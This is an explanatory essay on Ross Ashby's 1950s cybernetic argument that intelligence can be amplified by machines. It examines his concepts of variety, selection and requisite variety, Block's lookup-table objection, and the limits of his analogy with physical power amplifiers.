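# Can general intelligence be artificially amplified? The arguments from cybernetics

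## What did the cyberneticians mean by amplifying intelligence?

Intelligence amplification is the idea that a machine could multiply intellectual power as an engine multiplies muscle power. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) proposed it in 1956, drawing on cybernetics, a science of control and communication that mathematicians, engineers and physiologists had begun to develop in the 1940s. Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many possible ones, that the amount of selection can be measured, and that people who can do only a little of it can build a machine that does a lot.

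### Cybernetics and Ashby

Cybernetics took shape at the Macy conferences, a series of meetings that began in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *A Summary Account of Macy Conference Attendees and Activities*. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead and the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener discussed feedback in living things and societies there. Wiener gave the field its public name in *Cybernetics* (1948), and defined it in the subtitle as "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

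Cyberneticians ask a distinctive kind of question, which Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) illustrates with a rabbit's egg growing into a rabbit. A physiologist may ask why the egg changes at all, and will find the answer in energy, such as the fat the egg has to burn. The cybernetician takes the energy for granted and asks why the egg becomes a rabbit and not a dog or a fish. Ashby always starts from everything that might have happened and then looks for what narrowed it down. He explains intelligence the same way, starting from all the possible answers and looking for what narrows them down.

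Ashby came to cybernetics from medicine. Peter Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of Ashby's writings begins with a device for measuring the conductivity of blood serum, continues with 1930s papers on brain anatomy and intelligence, and includes writing on electroconvulsive therapy as late as 1954. Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House in Gloucester when the textbook came out, and his preface gives the purpose of the work as learning how to restore normal function to a patient, an organism "of fearful complexity". He also had wide influence outside psychiatry. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, lists the social scientist Herbert Simon, the management theorist Stafford Beer and the biologist Stuart Kauffman among those he influenced.

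Ashby worked out his argument about intelligence over nine years, beginning with chess. The proceedings of the ninth Macy conference, in March 1952, contain four pages by him on a mechanical chess player. That May he published *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) in a philosophy journal. He used chess to address the broader question of whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. He answered that it can, so long as it can use information from its own experience.

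Ashby's main statement followed in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which appeared in *Automata Studies*, a collection that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, edited with the computer scientist John McCarthy. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, published the same year, ends its last chapter, on amplifying regulation, with a section of about two pages on amplifying intelligence. In May 1961 Ashby presented *What is an intelligent machine?* (1961) at a computer conference in Los Angeles. He wrote in the abstract that people can make machines "as intelligent as we please", but he added the limit that neither a machine nor a person can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. Roger Conant later reprinted the chess paper, the amplifier paper and the 1961 paper side by side in *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981), a collection of Ashby's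 writings, and the three read best as one argument.

### Why Ashby wanted such a machine

Ashby wrote in the amplifier paper that "we have built a civilization beyond our understanding", and he thought it was getting out of hand. Mathematics and the sciences also had hard problems, but the social and economic ones worried him most because so much depended on them. In the textbook he expresses the same worry in medical terms, listing untreated psychoses, declining societies and faltering economies together as ills that defeat people by their complexity. The older scientific method of varying one factor at a time fails on such systems because changing one part changes many others.

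Ashby thought that people faced with problems like these instinctively look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. He considered the search hopeless and cited intelligence tests as evidence. He pointed to the empty space on the right of a graph of adult IQ scores from the psychologist David Wechsler, and reported that few people score above 150 and nobody above 200. He concluded that human intellect has a limit, as human muscle does.

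That evidence is weaker than it looks. An adult IQ measures only how far someone is from the average of their age group, whereas kilograms measure how much a person can lift. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so on a bell curve about one adult in 2,300 scores above 150 and fewer than one in ten billion above 200. The right-hand side of the graph would therefore be just as empty if everybody alive were twice as clever. Ashby's practical point doesn't depend on the graph, though. Outstanding minds are rare by definition, and nobody had been found who could keep a whole industrial economy in mind.

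Ashby saw a difficulty in having a group of experts design a regulator for a system that no single mind can regulate. The experts are human too. A team of sociologists has only the capacity of its members, so it is unclear how it could build something able to regulate a system beyond that capacity. His answer was that one regulator can bring a second into existence, and the second may have greater capacity. The amplifier paper applies this idea to problem-solving. Ashby wanted a machine for problems beyond the human intellect, built by people who are "quite averagely human", and he believed that work on it could start at once.

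### The working vocabulary

The argument uses a handful of terms. Most come from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and they need no mathematics beyond logarithms.

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable things in a set. The row of letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve members and a variety of three. The count depends on what the observer can tell apart. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has a variety of 64 when seen from close by, but only 36 when the observer is too far away to tell one arm from the other.

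Variety is often easier to work with as a logarithm to base 2, measured in *bits*. One bit is the variety of two possibilities, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits, because 2 to the power 5.7 is about 52. Logarithms let us add varieties that we would otherwise have to multiply. Suppose a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex (3 bits), while his wife can tell their sex but not their breed (1 bit). Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

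*Selection* is the reduction of many possibilities to fewer, and it is measured by the fall in variety. Naming the suit of a card cuts 52 possibilities to 13, a selection of 2 bits. A further selection of 3 bits leaves 0.7 of a bit, so the card is still not fully determined. Somebody or something, even a coin toss, has to supply the rest.

For Ashby, intelligence is *appropriate* selection, meaning selection that meets a stated goal more often than chance would. A blindfolded person who draws one card from the pack makes the full 5.7-bit selection without showing any intelligence. If the goal is to draw the queen of hearts, that person succeeds one time in 52, and only a higher success rate counts as intelligent.

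*Constraint* exists when a set has less variety than its parts would allow if they varied freely. British traffic lights have three lamps, so eight combinations of lit and unlit are possible, but the lights use only four, which reduces the variety from three bits to two. A constraint helps anyone searching for an answer because it rules out candidates before the search begins.

A *regulator* is anything that keeps an outcome within limits in spite of disturbances. Ashby's example is a laboratory water bath that has to stay at one temperature while draughts cool it, sunshine warms it, and people put cold objects into it. Each disturbance needs its own response, so a regulator that can respond in only one way will fail. Ashby generalised this as the *law of requisite variety*: a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as its own variety allows. He saw social problems in the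 same way, as problems of finding an arrangement that stays within set limits. His sample specification for a well-run society includes fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family.

Finally, a *black box* is a system that people judge only by its inputs and outputs. A radio's owner may know nothing about its circuits and still know exactly how each position of the switch changes the sound. Ashby was willing to judge intelligence the same way, by the answers a box gives to hard questions, and much depends on whether he was justified in doing so.

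### The argument in four sentences

Ashby's own summary of the amplifier paper comes down to this:

1. Getting the answer to a problem is essentially a matter of selecting it from the possible answers.
2. Selection can be amplified.
3. So a system that contains a selection-amplifier can be more selective than the person who built it.
4. Such a system can, in principle, solve problems beyond the intellectual powers of its designer.

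The opening claim sounds odd, since most people think of a genius as somebody who produces a great deal. Ashby thought this admiration misplaced, because a willing interpreter can get any number of ideas from a kaleidoscope or a sheep's entrails. In his example, a doodling child happens to write the correct equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. Learning mathematics makes the child less productive, because the wrong versions stop appearing. To measure the selection involved, Ashby counts thirteen symbols in the equation and allows each to be any of fifty signs. This gives about 2⁷³ possible strings, so picking out this one is a 73-bit selection.

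He found the same thing in intelligence tests. In one, a child sees a toy car, a dog and a shoe; the tester covers the dog and asks what is under the cover. To pass, the child must select one word from all the words it might say. A chess move, a missing word and a wage policy all fit the definition equally well, so the argument, if it works at all, is about general intelligence rather than skill at a particular task.

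The argument depends mostly on the claim that selection can be amplified. Ashby supports this claim with an analogy to engines and a design for a machine developed from the homeostat, a device he had already built that keeps changing its own internal settings until it is stable. But a more selective machine is not necessarily able to solve harder problems. A thousand coin tosses select one sequence out of 2 to the power 1,000, which is far more selection than any person performs in an afternoon, yet they solve nothing. A selection-amplifier is an intelligence-amplifier only if the additional selection is appropriate as well as large, and if it happens within the lifetime of the person who needs the answer.

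### Three things that "amplified intelligence" can mean

The phrase "amplifying intelligence" has always been ambiguous. When *Automata Studies* came out, Time magazine covered Ashby's paper in its science pages. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* opens with the question of whether thinking machines will ever be as intelligent as the brains that create them, which compares a machine with its maker. The next sentence makes a comparison with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the driver's muscle power. That comparison is about how much the driver can now move, not whether the bulldozer is stronger than the engineer who designed it.

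Ashby's own paper makes this confusion easy. He argues that a machine of the kind he proposes can *outdo its maker* by finding solutions that its maker could not. Later cyberneticians kept to this sense. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, an entry in an online cybernetics dictionary, defines the term as a process that raises the power of appropriate selection above the intelligence of whatever controls the process. Its example is a chess program that computes more alternatives than its programmer could and remembers its successes and failures better. One can test a claim of this kind by having the machine work alone and comparing its results with what its builder can do.

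Yet when Ashby explains why anyone should want an amplifier, he describes *a person who thinks better with a tool*. He writes that a workman today comes to the job with a thousand horsepower, and that a brain-worker with an amplifier of the same ratio would bring an IQ of a million to a problem. This is closer to what people now call augmentation, where tools, notations and methods raise what a person can do but the person still does the thinking. A machine that beats its maker at chess is not evidence of augmentation, because the maker may play no better than before.

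Amplification can also mean that *a person and a machine do better together* than either does alone. Ashby comes close to this in the textbook, with an example in which twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may well fail if they run from room to room working the controls by hand, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and look after two thousand air-conditioners, which would presumably drift out of order without them. A fair test would compare the men and machines together with the men alone and with the machines alone. The comparison with the machines alone is easy to forget, but it matters because adding a person can make the result worse. A weak chess player who keeps overruling a strong program will do better than they would alone, but worse than the program would.

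## Does a black box that answers hard questions show that intelligence can be amplified?

Ashby's shortest argument for intelligence amplification comes at the end of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He warned readers that he had developed his last two chapters "somewhat speculatively", and he hedged almost every step. With his hedges kept, the argument runs:

1. Solving a problem is "largely, perhaps entirely" a matter of appropriate selection.
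2. Many intelligence tests essentially score the candidate's power of appropriate selection.
3. So it is "not impossible" that intellectual power "may be equivalent to" power of appropriate selection.
4. If a talking black box persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, "we could hardly deny" that it was showing the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence.
5. Power of selection can be amplified.
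6. So "it seems to follow" that intellectual power, like physical power, can be amplified.

Ashby uses the black box at step 4 only to persuade the reader that anything that selects well enough behaves intelligently. He introduces amplification separately, at step 5, drawing on his earlier discussion of regulators.

He was right to keep the two apart, because watching the box could never show amplification. A loudspeaker that fills a hall may be amplifying a singer's voice or playing a record. Telling which requires comparing what goes in with what comes out, and an observer who treats a box as black doesn't examine what its builders put in. The box's answers can show that it has a great deal of problem-solving power, but not how much of that power the builders supplied.

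### Is every problem a selection?

Ashby takes his evidence for step 1 from books of puzzles. To solve a puzzle about the number of apples in John's sack, the reader must pick one number from all the possible numbers. In other puzzles, the reader must find one pencil line through a pattern of dots, or one way of fitting letters into a set of spaces. Children's tests include naming a common object, which works like the test with the covered dog, and saying how to find a ball in a field. Several paths would lead to the ball, so the child needs to find only one of "the suitable few". If one path in sixteen were suitable, choosing a suitable path would be a selection of 4 bits, regardless of the total number of paths.

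Ashby found it difficult to think of any problem, playful or serious, that could not be described as selection. Nobody is likely to find one, partly because the claim is so weak. We can put any answer in a set with everything that isn't an answer and say that the solver selected it. For example, we can truthfully describe a marathon runner as selecting one sequence of muscle movements from all possible sequences, but this leaves out everything that makes marathons hard. Step 1 contributes nothing to the argument until Ashby adds that the selecting is the difficult part.

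In the amplifier paper, he adds that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas" and that a genius is remarkable for winnowing them. He then extends the example of the child's doodled equation, which is one string out of about 2⁷³. Suppose each collision turns an air molecule left or right, and we read the turns as binary digits. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are so numerous and collide so often that they spell out the equation correctly more than a hundred thousand times a second. But about 10²² wrong strings occur for every correct one, and nothing in the air marks the correct one.

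That argument holds for random generators, but it describes people less well. A checker that tested a million random strings a second would need nearly 400 million years to get through all the strings of thirteen symbols, so a student who finds the equation in an afternoon must be starting from far better candidates than random strings. Ashby could answer that a student who thinks only of plausible equations has already done most of the selecting, perhaps without noticing. That is correct as he defines the terms, but he then counts any hard part of generating as discriminating, so the claim that generating is easy and discriminating is hard becomes true by definition.

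How far the slogan holds in practice depends on the problem. A chess program can easily list the legal moves, but choosing among them is hard. The introduction that precedes Ashby's paper in Conant's collection, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, uses chess moves as its first example and concludes only that a selecting program amplifies intelligence "to the extent that the essence of intelligence is selection". With a mathematical proof or a peace treaty, producing a candidate worth checking may take most of the effort.

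Step 2 gives less support than it appears to. Testers score children by their selections, much as a nurse reads temperature from the length of a column of mercury. The reading is useful because length and temperature go together in ordinary thermometers, even though they are different things. Similarly, in ordinary children, right answers go together with understanding the question, remembering, and being able to cope with the next question. A child who had seen the answer sheet would select perfectly but show much less of these abilities. Ashby's "not impossible" and "may be" at step 3 are therefore about as strong a claim as the tests can support.

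### Selecting and selecting well

Ashby uses the word "appropriate" when discussing problems, tests and the talking box, but drops it when he recalls that selection can be amplified. If step 5 is about selection of any kind, the argument fails, because tossing coins is also selection and doesn't solve problems.

The argument is easy to repair, because Ashby's own examples of amplified selection are examples of appropriate selection. One is a thermostat for a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, so the thermostat correctly makes 36,500 one-bit selections a year. Step 5 should therefore read "power of *appropriate* selection can be amplified". Whether that is true depends on how a small selection by a builder can lead to a large one by a machine.

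Ashby held in 1961 that nothing selects better than chance without information. A coin has none, because nothing about the goal affects how it lands. A thermostat does better because it contains a thermometer. A box that answers hard questions must also get information from somewhere, whether from the wording of the questions, its builders, or its own interactions with the world.

### Bits are not difficulty

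The word "power" raises a harder problem, because making many correct selections doesn't make a thermostat a better mathematician than a schoolchild. At the rate Ashby gives, the thermostat performs 73 bits of correct selection in under eighteen hours, as much as it takes to pick out the trigonometric equation. It does this 500 times a year.

Counting bits is misleading because it measures how many possibilities a selector rules out, which has little to do with how hard it is to tell which ones to rule out. Multiplying 83 by 97 means selecting 8,051 from the numbers up to 10,000, a selection of about 13 bits, and most people can do it with a pencil in a minute. Finding which two primes below 100 multiply to give 8,051 means selecting from only 325 pairs, or just over 8 bits. But the obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, and the first that works is 83, the twenty-third. The second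 problem is harder even though it requires a smaller selection, and the difference in difficulty grows quickly as the primes get longer.

Ashby knew that his measure depends on the set one starts from. In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp is treated as 15,000 dots, each with ten possible intensities, the answer is nearly 50,000 bits. If it is treated as the Queen's choice from three designs on her desk, the answer is about 1.6 bits. Both answers are right because the measure applies to the act of choosing, not to the stamp. Two black boxes can therefore give the same reply even if one searched a million candidates and the other compared two. This makes the measure awkward to use on a black box, since an outside observer sees only the answer and not the set it came from.

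"Power" at step 5 is a quantity of bits, while "intellectual power" at step 3 is an ability to solve difficult problems. Ashby introduces difficulty only by describing the talking box as answering *difficult* questions, and his measure of selection doesn't include it. This is the most serious gap in the inference as he published it. The thermostat shows that people can build something that makes more correct selections than they care to make themselves, but not that they can build something to solve problems they find too hard.

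Measuring power over a class of problems can close the gap. A box has more power than a person over a class if it finds acceptable answers more often in the same time and from the same information. By this definition, a thermostat has more power than its owner over controlling the temperature of water baths. But a box with that power may have none over economics or number theory, so anyone who claims amplification for a class of hard problems has to show it for that class.

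### A machine that looks up its answers

Another objection to step 4 is that a box might answer well without being intelligent at all. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had proposed replacing the question of whether a machine can think with the question of whether it can pass for human in a typed conversation with a questioner. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy replied in 1956 with an imaginary machine that looks up a prepared response to every possible input, as if in a dictionary. They thought such a machine would meet Turing's criterion without doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking. Their reply, which the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, is the best-known objection to Ashby's talking box. It appears in their preface to *Automata Studies*, the book that also contains Ashby's amplifier paper.

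The philosopher Ned Block worked the idea out in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines an hour-long typed conversation. People type at a limited speed and English has a limited number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the questioner replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

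Block imagines a machine that would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed. He concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. But if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he would count the intelligence it showed as its own. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. He contrasts this with behaviourism, here the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity to respond sensibly.

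The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, though he calls the figure "utterly arbitrary". An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition has to hold in every imaginable case, so an imaginary machine is enough to refute one. Copeland accepts this but argues that Turing was not offering a definition and needed his test to work only in the actual world, where no such table could exist. The mathematician Max Newman remarked in a discussion that a simple program could find the best move in chess if it ran for thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the question of time was the one involving "all the real technical difficulty".

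Some of Block's critics defend behaviourism more directly. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of flaws in its linguistic behaviour, so there is no need to look inside it. For example, the machine cannot discuss this morning's news if its table was recorded last year. Block had foreseen that example and answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years is still intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed amending behaviourism to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without letting the search grow exponentially. This rules out the giant table, but as Block points out, it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, which behaviourists had wanted to avoid.

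The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is as unintelligent as it looks. He imagines a program that takes a working computer model of somebody's mind and works out in advance how it would reply to each of the 10³⁶⁷ things a questioner might type on the first turn, and then on every later turn until the hour runs out. This produces a table like Block's, except that nobody composed the replies. If a questioner says that his name is Pradeep, the model stores this fact in memory, whereas the table spreads it across all the branches in which somebody has given that name and later asks for it. McDermott regards the table as a bizarre but faithful optimisation of the model, and argues that anyone who grants the model mental states should grant them to the table too.

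That is hard to accept as it stands. A printed table of logarithms also replaces a calculation with its results, and few people would say that the book calculates. But comparing McDermott's story with Block's shows how little we can learn about amplification from a black box. Suppose the two tables contain exactly the same replies, but a team of people thought of every reply in the first, while a program generated those in the second, including some that might never have occurred to its programmers. An outside observer could not tell the boxes apart, although only the second might be an amplifier. Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same distinction about chess, arguing that if a programmer explicitly specifies all the good moves, the computer can be no better than its designer.

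Block's machine is therefore a weaker objection to Ashby's claim than to behaviourism about the mind. Ashby wrote only that the box would show the "behavioral equivalent" of high intelligence, and Block's machine does show that. Block also asks what it takes to have thought or reason at all, whereas Ashby was interested in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another, which Block sets aside. In the amplifier paper, Ashby declined to inquire into the real nature of intelligence because "we have problems and we want answers". A correct answer about how to cure a disease is useful even if the machine that gives it has no intelligence.

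The objection does limit what the box's answers can show. Sensible conversation is poor evidence of amplification, since a builder could in principle have supplied every line. Correct answers to problems that none of the builders could solve are much better evidence, because the builders can't have written down what they didn't know. Even then, somebody has to check for outside help. Block describes a man named Jones who seems to be a genius because he plays two grandmasters at once, but he is only relaying each grandmaster's moves to the other. Jones could be a poor player on his own, and a black box with a telephone line could relay other people's answers in the same way.

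### Who finds the problem?

Ashby's puzzles all start with a given question and a more or less defined set of possible answers. Critics can fairly object that much of what people admire in thinkers comes earlier, in noticing a problem or seeing what kind of thing would count as an answer.

In a well-known puzzle, the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A solver who searches through arrangements of dominoes has an enormous number to try. Another solver notices that every domino must cover one black square and one white one, and that the missing corners are the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the answer is no. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time, since choosing between yes and no is only a one-bit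 selection. The second solver's intelligence lay in thinking about colours, which are not part of the question.

The communication theorist Klaus Krippendorff allows for this in *Intelligence*, an entry in the same online dictionary of cybernetics that defines amplification. He divides intelligence into the ability to draw appropriate distinctions and the ability to choose better than chance among the things distinguished. He calls drawing distinctions creative, and finds it in innovations, unconventional perspectives and avant-garde art, but also in social deviance. Choosing is reductive, and depends on how much information someone applies. Krippendorff thinks Ashby attended largely to choosing, and that intelligence tests do the same because they "assume predrawn distinctions" and offer a fixed number of alternatives.

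Ashby answers that whatever a creative person comes up with, whether a new question or the idea of looking at colours, can be written down, and everything that can be written down is already in the set of all strings of symbols. Drawing a distinction is therefore one more selection, from a larger set. He treats goals the same way in the amplifier paper. When people specify a society with limited unemployment and crime, he counts the specification as their selection, and its size depends on what other conditions they might have named.

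The answer is consistent, but it loses most of what made the selection view useful. If the set contains every possible string, each further symbol multiplies the number of candidates by fifty, and nobody has said how to recognise a good question among them. We can check a proposed equation against the rules of trigonometry, but we have no comparable rule for whether a question was worth asking, and people often find out only years later. Krippendorff's definition describes the situation better because it limits Ashby's claim to choosing and treats making distinctions as a separate ability, which a machine might or might not have.

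Machines may be able to do the creative half too. Krippendorff's definition doesn't limit it to people, and a program that tries out different ways of describing a problem would be drawing distinctions of a kind. But showing that it did this well would require a way to score distinctions, which Ashby's argument doesn't provide. In the amplifier that Principia Cybernetica Web describes, people still set the criterion from outside, and the machine stops when it meets that criterion.

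### The version that survives

With these repairs, the inference becomes longer and more modest:

1. Some problems have a stated goal, a supply of candidate answers, and a way of telling whether a candidate meets the goal. To solve one of these is to select an acceptable candidate.
2. If a box persistently solves problems of this kind that its builders can't solve in the time available, and nobody is feeding it the answers, then it has more power over that class of problems than they have.
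3. People can build such a box by doing less selecting themselves than the box goes on to do.
4. So people can amplify problem-solving power over that class of problems.

This version needs no theory of what intelligence is, so it can omit Ashby's step 3, and it doesn't depend on whether a look-up table thinks. But its conclusion can't use Ashby's phrase "intellectual power", which covers finding problems as well as solving them and isn't limited to one class of problems. The argument is valid, and its first two steps are hard to dispute. Its third step is a claim about what people can build, and Ashby's thermostat supports that claim only for problems about as hard as keeping a bath warm.

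## Is amplifying selection like amplifying physical power?

Ashby thought people could build a machine more selective than themselves. He argued that the reasons to doubt this were no better than the reasons engineers once had to doubt that a machine could multiply a man's strength. Steam engines then did so without breaking any law of physics, and he thought the same method would work for selection.

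### The stoker and the crane driver

Physicists measure work as force times distance. With a lever, a man who pushes down with the weight of 50 kilograms through a metre can raise 500 kilograms, but only by ten centimetres. Pulleys and cogs also increase force by reducing distance. In the amplifier paper, part of the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* in Conant's collection, Ashby supposes that medieval engineers often drew the natural conclusion that no machine worked by a man can amplify his power, because it gives out no more work than he puts in.

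The rule is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Ashby's counterexample is a stoker who keeps all the wheels of a factory turning by shovelling coal. In the first stage, he supplies all the energy to lift the coal into the furnace. In the second, the burning coal supplies the energy to make steam and turn the wheels. Each stage conserves energy, but the second can involve far more of it than the first. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, while burning it releases roughly 25 million.

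*An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a crane that works in the same way and runs on compressed air. The operator lifts one end of a light lever, and the other end partly blocks a valve through which air has been escaping. The air then collects in a bellows and pushes up the load. As the load rises, it reopens the valve, so the load stops at a height that depends on where the operator holds the lever. A force of one pound moving through one inch at the lever can produce a force of a thousand pounds moving through one inch at the load, and none of the operator's work goes into lifting the load.

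Ashby defines an *amplifier* as a device that, given a little of something, gives out a lot of it. A few amplifiers magnify the input itself, as the lens of a film projector does. Most use the input to control the flow from a reservoir, and Ashby calls the reservoir's contribution *supplementation*. Almost all of a crane's output is supplementation. A constant ratio of output to input is not very important in general. A radio amplifier needs one because it has to multiply loud and quiet sounds equally, but a crane only needs controls the driver can move and a lift much stronger than the driver.

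### Two verdicts on the same crane

Ashby thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether a crane amplifies anything. Its designer will say it doesn't, because the power coming out never exceeds the total power going in. The driver is drawing on a supply of coal or oil, and Ashby compares him to a boy who seems strong only because his father does the lifting. The man who buys machinery for the quay will say it does, because it loads his ships quickly at the touch of a handle and he may be unable to load a locomotive at all without it. Ashby accepts both views, and advises people to think like the designer when building an amplifier and like the buyer when using it.

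The designer and the buyer disagree only about what to count as input. The designer counts the driver's effort and the coal, while the buyer counts only the driver's effort. Anyone who claims amplification therefore has to specify whose contribution they are comparing with the output.

In *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1953) noted that an amplifier "works by robbery" and concluded that his homeostat did not amplify. He reversed that conclusion in 1954.

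### Small selections that set off large ones

Ashby says a designer can copy the stoker by using a small power of selection to bring into action whatever will do the main selecting. For example, a gardener who wants to remove stones from soil can choose a sieve instead of picking out each stone. Choosing one of four sieves is a 2-bit selection. If the sieve then separates a thousand lumps into those that fall through and those that don't, it makes a thousand one-bit selections. The directors of a large firm do something similar when they appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the rest of the staff.

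In another of Ashby's examples, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. He decides on Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both selected the same plumber, but from sets of very different sizes.

The textbook adds an example of a job the person could not do by hand. The mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and threatens to disturb somebody's apparatus. The owner chooses a mains stabiliser from a manufacturer's catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer, which is a selection of one from three, or about 1.6 bits. If the stabiliser makes even a hundred one-bit corrections a second, it makes more than three billion in a year.

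Ashby also calculated the amplification for the thermostat, which makes 36,500 one-bit corrections a year. He supposed that building it takes 1,000 bits of selection, which gave an amplification of about 36 times.

### What selection cannot do

If selection is like energy, it should be impossible to create from nothing. Ashby gives two such limits. One is that when selection is made in stages, the total can't exceed the sum of the stages. That is why narrowing a pack of cards by 2 bits and then by 3 left a further 0.7 of a bit to find. Different selectors can carry out the stages. In Ashby's example, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who narrows the choice to two models and tosses a coin. An amplifier can bring in selection from elsewhere, as she did with the coin, but reaching the answer still requires the full amount.

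The other limit is the law of requisite variety. Ashby introduces it as a game in which a disturbance moves first and a regulator, seeing the move, replies. Suppose that the heater in his water bath has three settings, with these results:

| Disturbance | Low heat | Medium heat | High heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | right | 1° too hot | 2° too hot |
| Draught | 1° too cold | right | 1° too hot |
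| Cold object | 2° too cold | 1° too cold | right |

A regulator that can use all three settings always gets the temperature right. If the high setting breaks, the regulator can still deal with sunshine and draughts, but a cold object will leave the bath at least 1° too cold, so there are at least two outcomes. If the heater sticks at any one setting, there are three outcomes.

The general rule follows from the fact that no column contains the same outcome twice. To get the same outcome in every row, the regulator has to move to a new column each time. Once it has used all its columns, the next row must bring a different outcome. One outcome can therefore cover at most as many rows as there are columns, so a table with nine rows and three columns must produce at least three outcomes. Ashby measures each variety in bits, which turns the division into a subtraction:

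V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

In the water-bath table, the disturbances have a variety of 1.58 bits and the two heater settings have a variety of 1 bit, so the outcome has a variety of at least 0.58 bits. A single outcome would have a variety of zero, so there must be at least two. If a regulator has more variety than the disturbances, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, but variety can't fall below zero. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) includes this minimum in the formula.

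The simple formula assumes that every disturbance needs its own response. One of Ashby's exercises shows how easily this assumption can fail. A butler is expecting one of three guests, and his cellar contains only whisky, gin and sherry. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. Gin and sherry are enough for all three, because sherry suits both men. To apply the formula, we have to count the men as one disturbance. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, notes that the law depends heavily on this way of counting, and calls it the key assumption that real applications must satisfy.

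Sometimes a system doesn't need to respond. A tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing while the tortoise sits still. Ashby allows for this with a longer formula, in which the lower limit falls by a further log₂ k bits if the same response gives the same outcome for k different disturbances.

The regulator must also respond to the disturbance that has actually occurred. A regulator that chose the heater setting at random would have plenty of variety and would do no good. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, give a version of the law that covers this case, using entropy, which measures variety when some possibilities are likelier than others:

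H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − [H(regulator) − H(regulator | disturbance)]

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's response once we know the disturbance. For a reliable thermostat it is zero, so all of the regulator's variety counts. For a random one it equals H(regulator), so the bracket is zero and the regulator removes nothing. This captures part of what Ashby meant by appropriate selection precisely, but not all of it. A bath stuck at 90° has no variety in its outcome, but it is still the wrong temperature for someone who wants 37°. Girolami and colleagues therefore recommend judging a regulator by a separate measure of how well it meets its goal.

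The law sets a minimum and doesn't guarantee that a regulator will reach it. A butler with three drinks that none of his guests likes has enough variety by the simple count but can't please any of them.

Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety, like the conservation of energy, forbids direct magnification but allows supplementation. Someone who can make only 1,000 bits of selection in a year can't personally correct 36,500 bits of disturbance, but a thermostat can, because it has its own thermometer and controls the heater itself. He applied the same reasoning to Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly called total. Ashby argued that Hitler himself could supply only one man-power of regulation, and that any more had to come from the people who carried out his orders.

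But conservation of energy is a discovery about the physical world, while the law of requisite variety is, as Ryan points out, a mathematical theorem. Ashby says that it "owes nothing to experiment" and compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't. No invention will break it, but it applies to a real machine only if somebody has drawn up the right table. It is also an inequality, whereas energy has to balance exactly. Variety can disappear, as when a tortoise's shell reduces many different blows to the same negligible effect.

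### Joules and bits

The analogy is weakest when we try to measure the amplification. An engineer can compare the energy from the driver's arm with the energy from the coal because a joule is the same quantity in both. The number of bits in a selection depends on the starting set, as it did with the design of the penny stamp. If the secretary used a national directory of five million numbers, her selection would rise from 15.6 bits to 22.3. The amplification would appear larger, even though her employer would get the same plumber.

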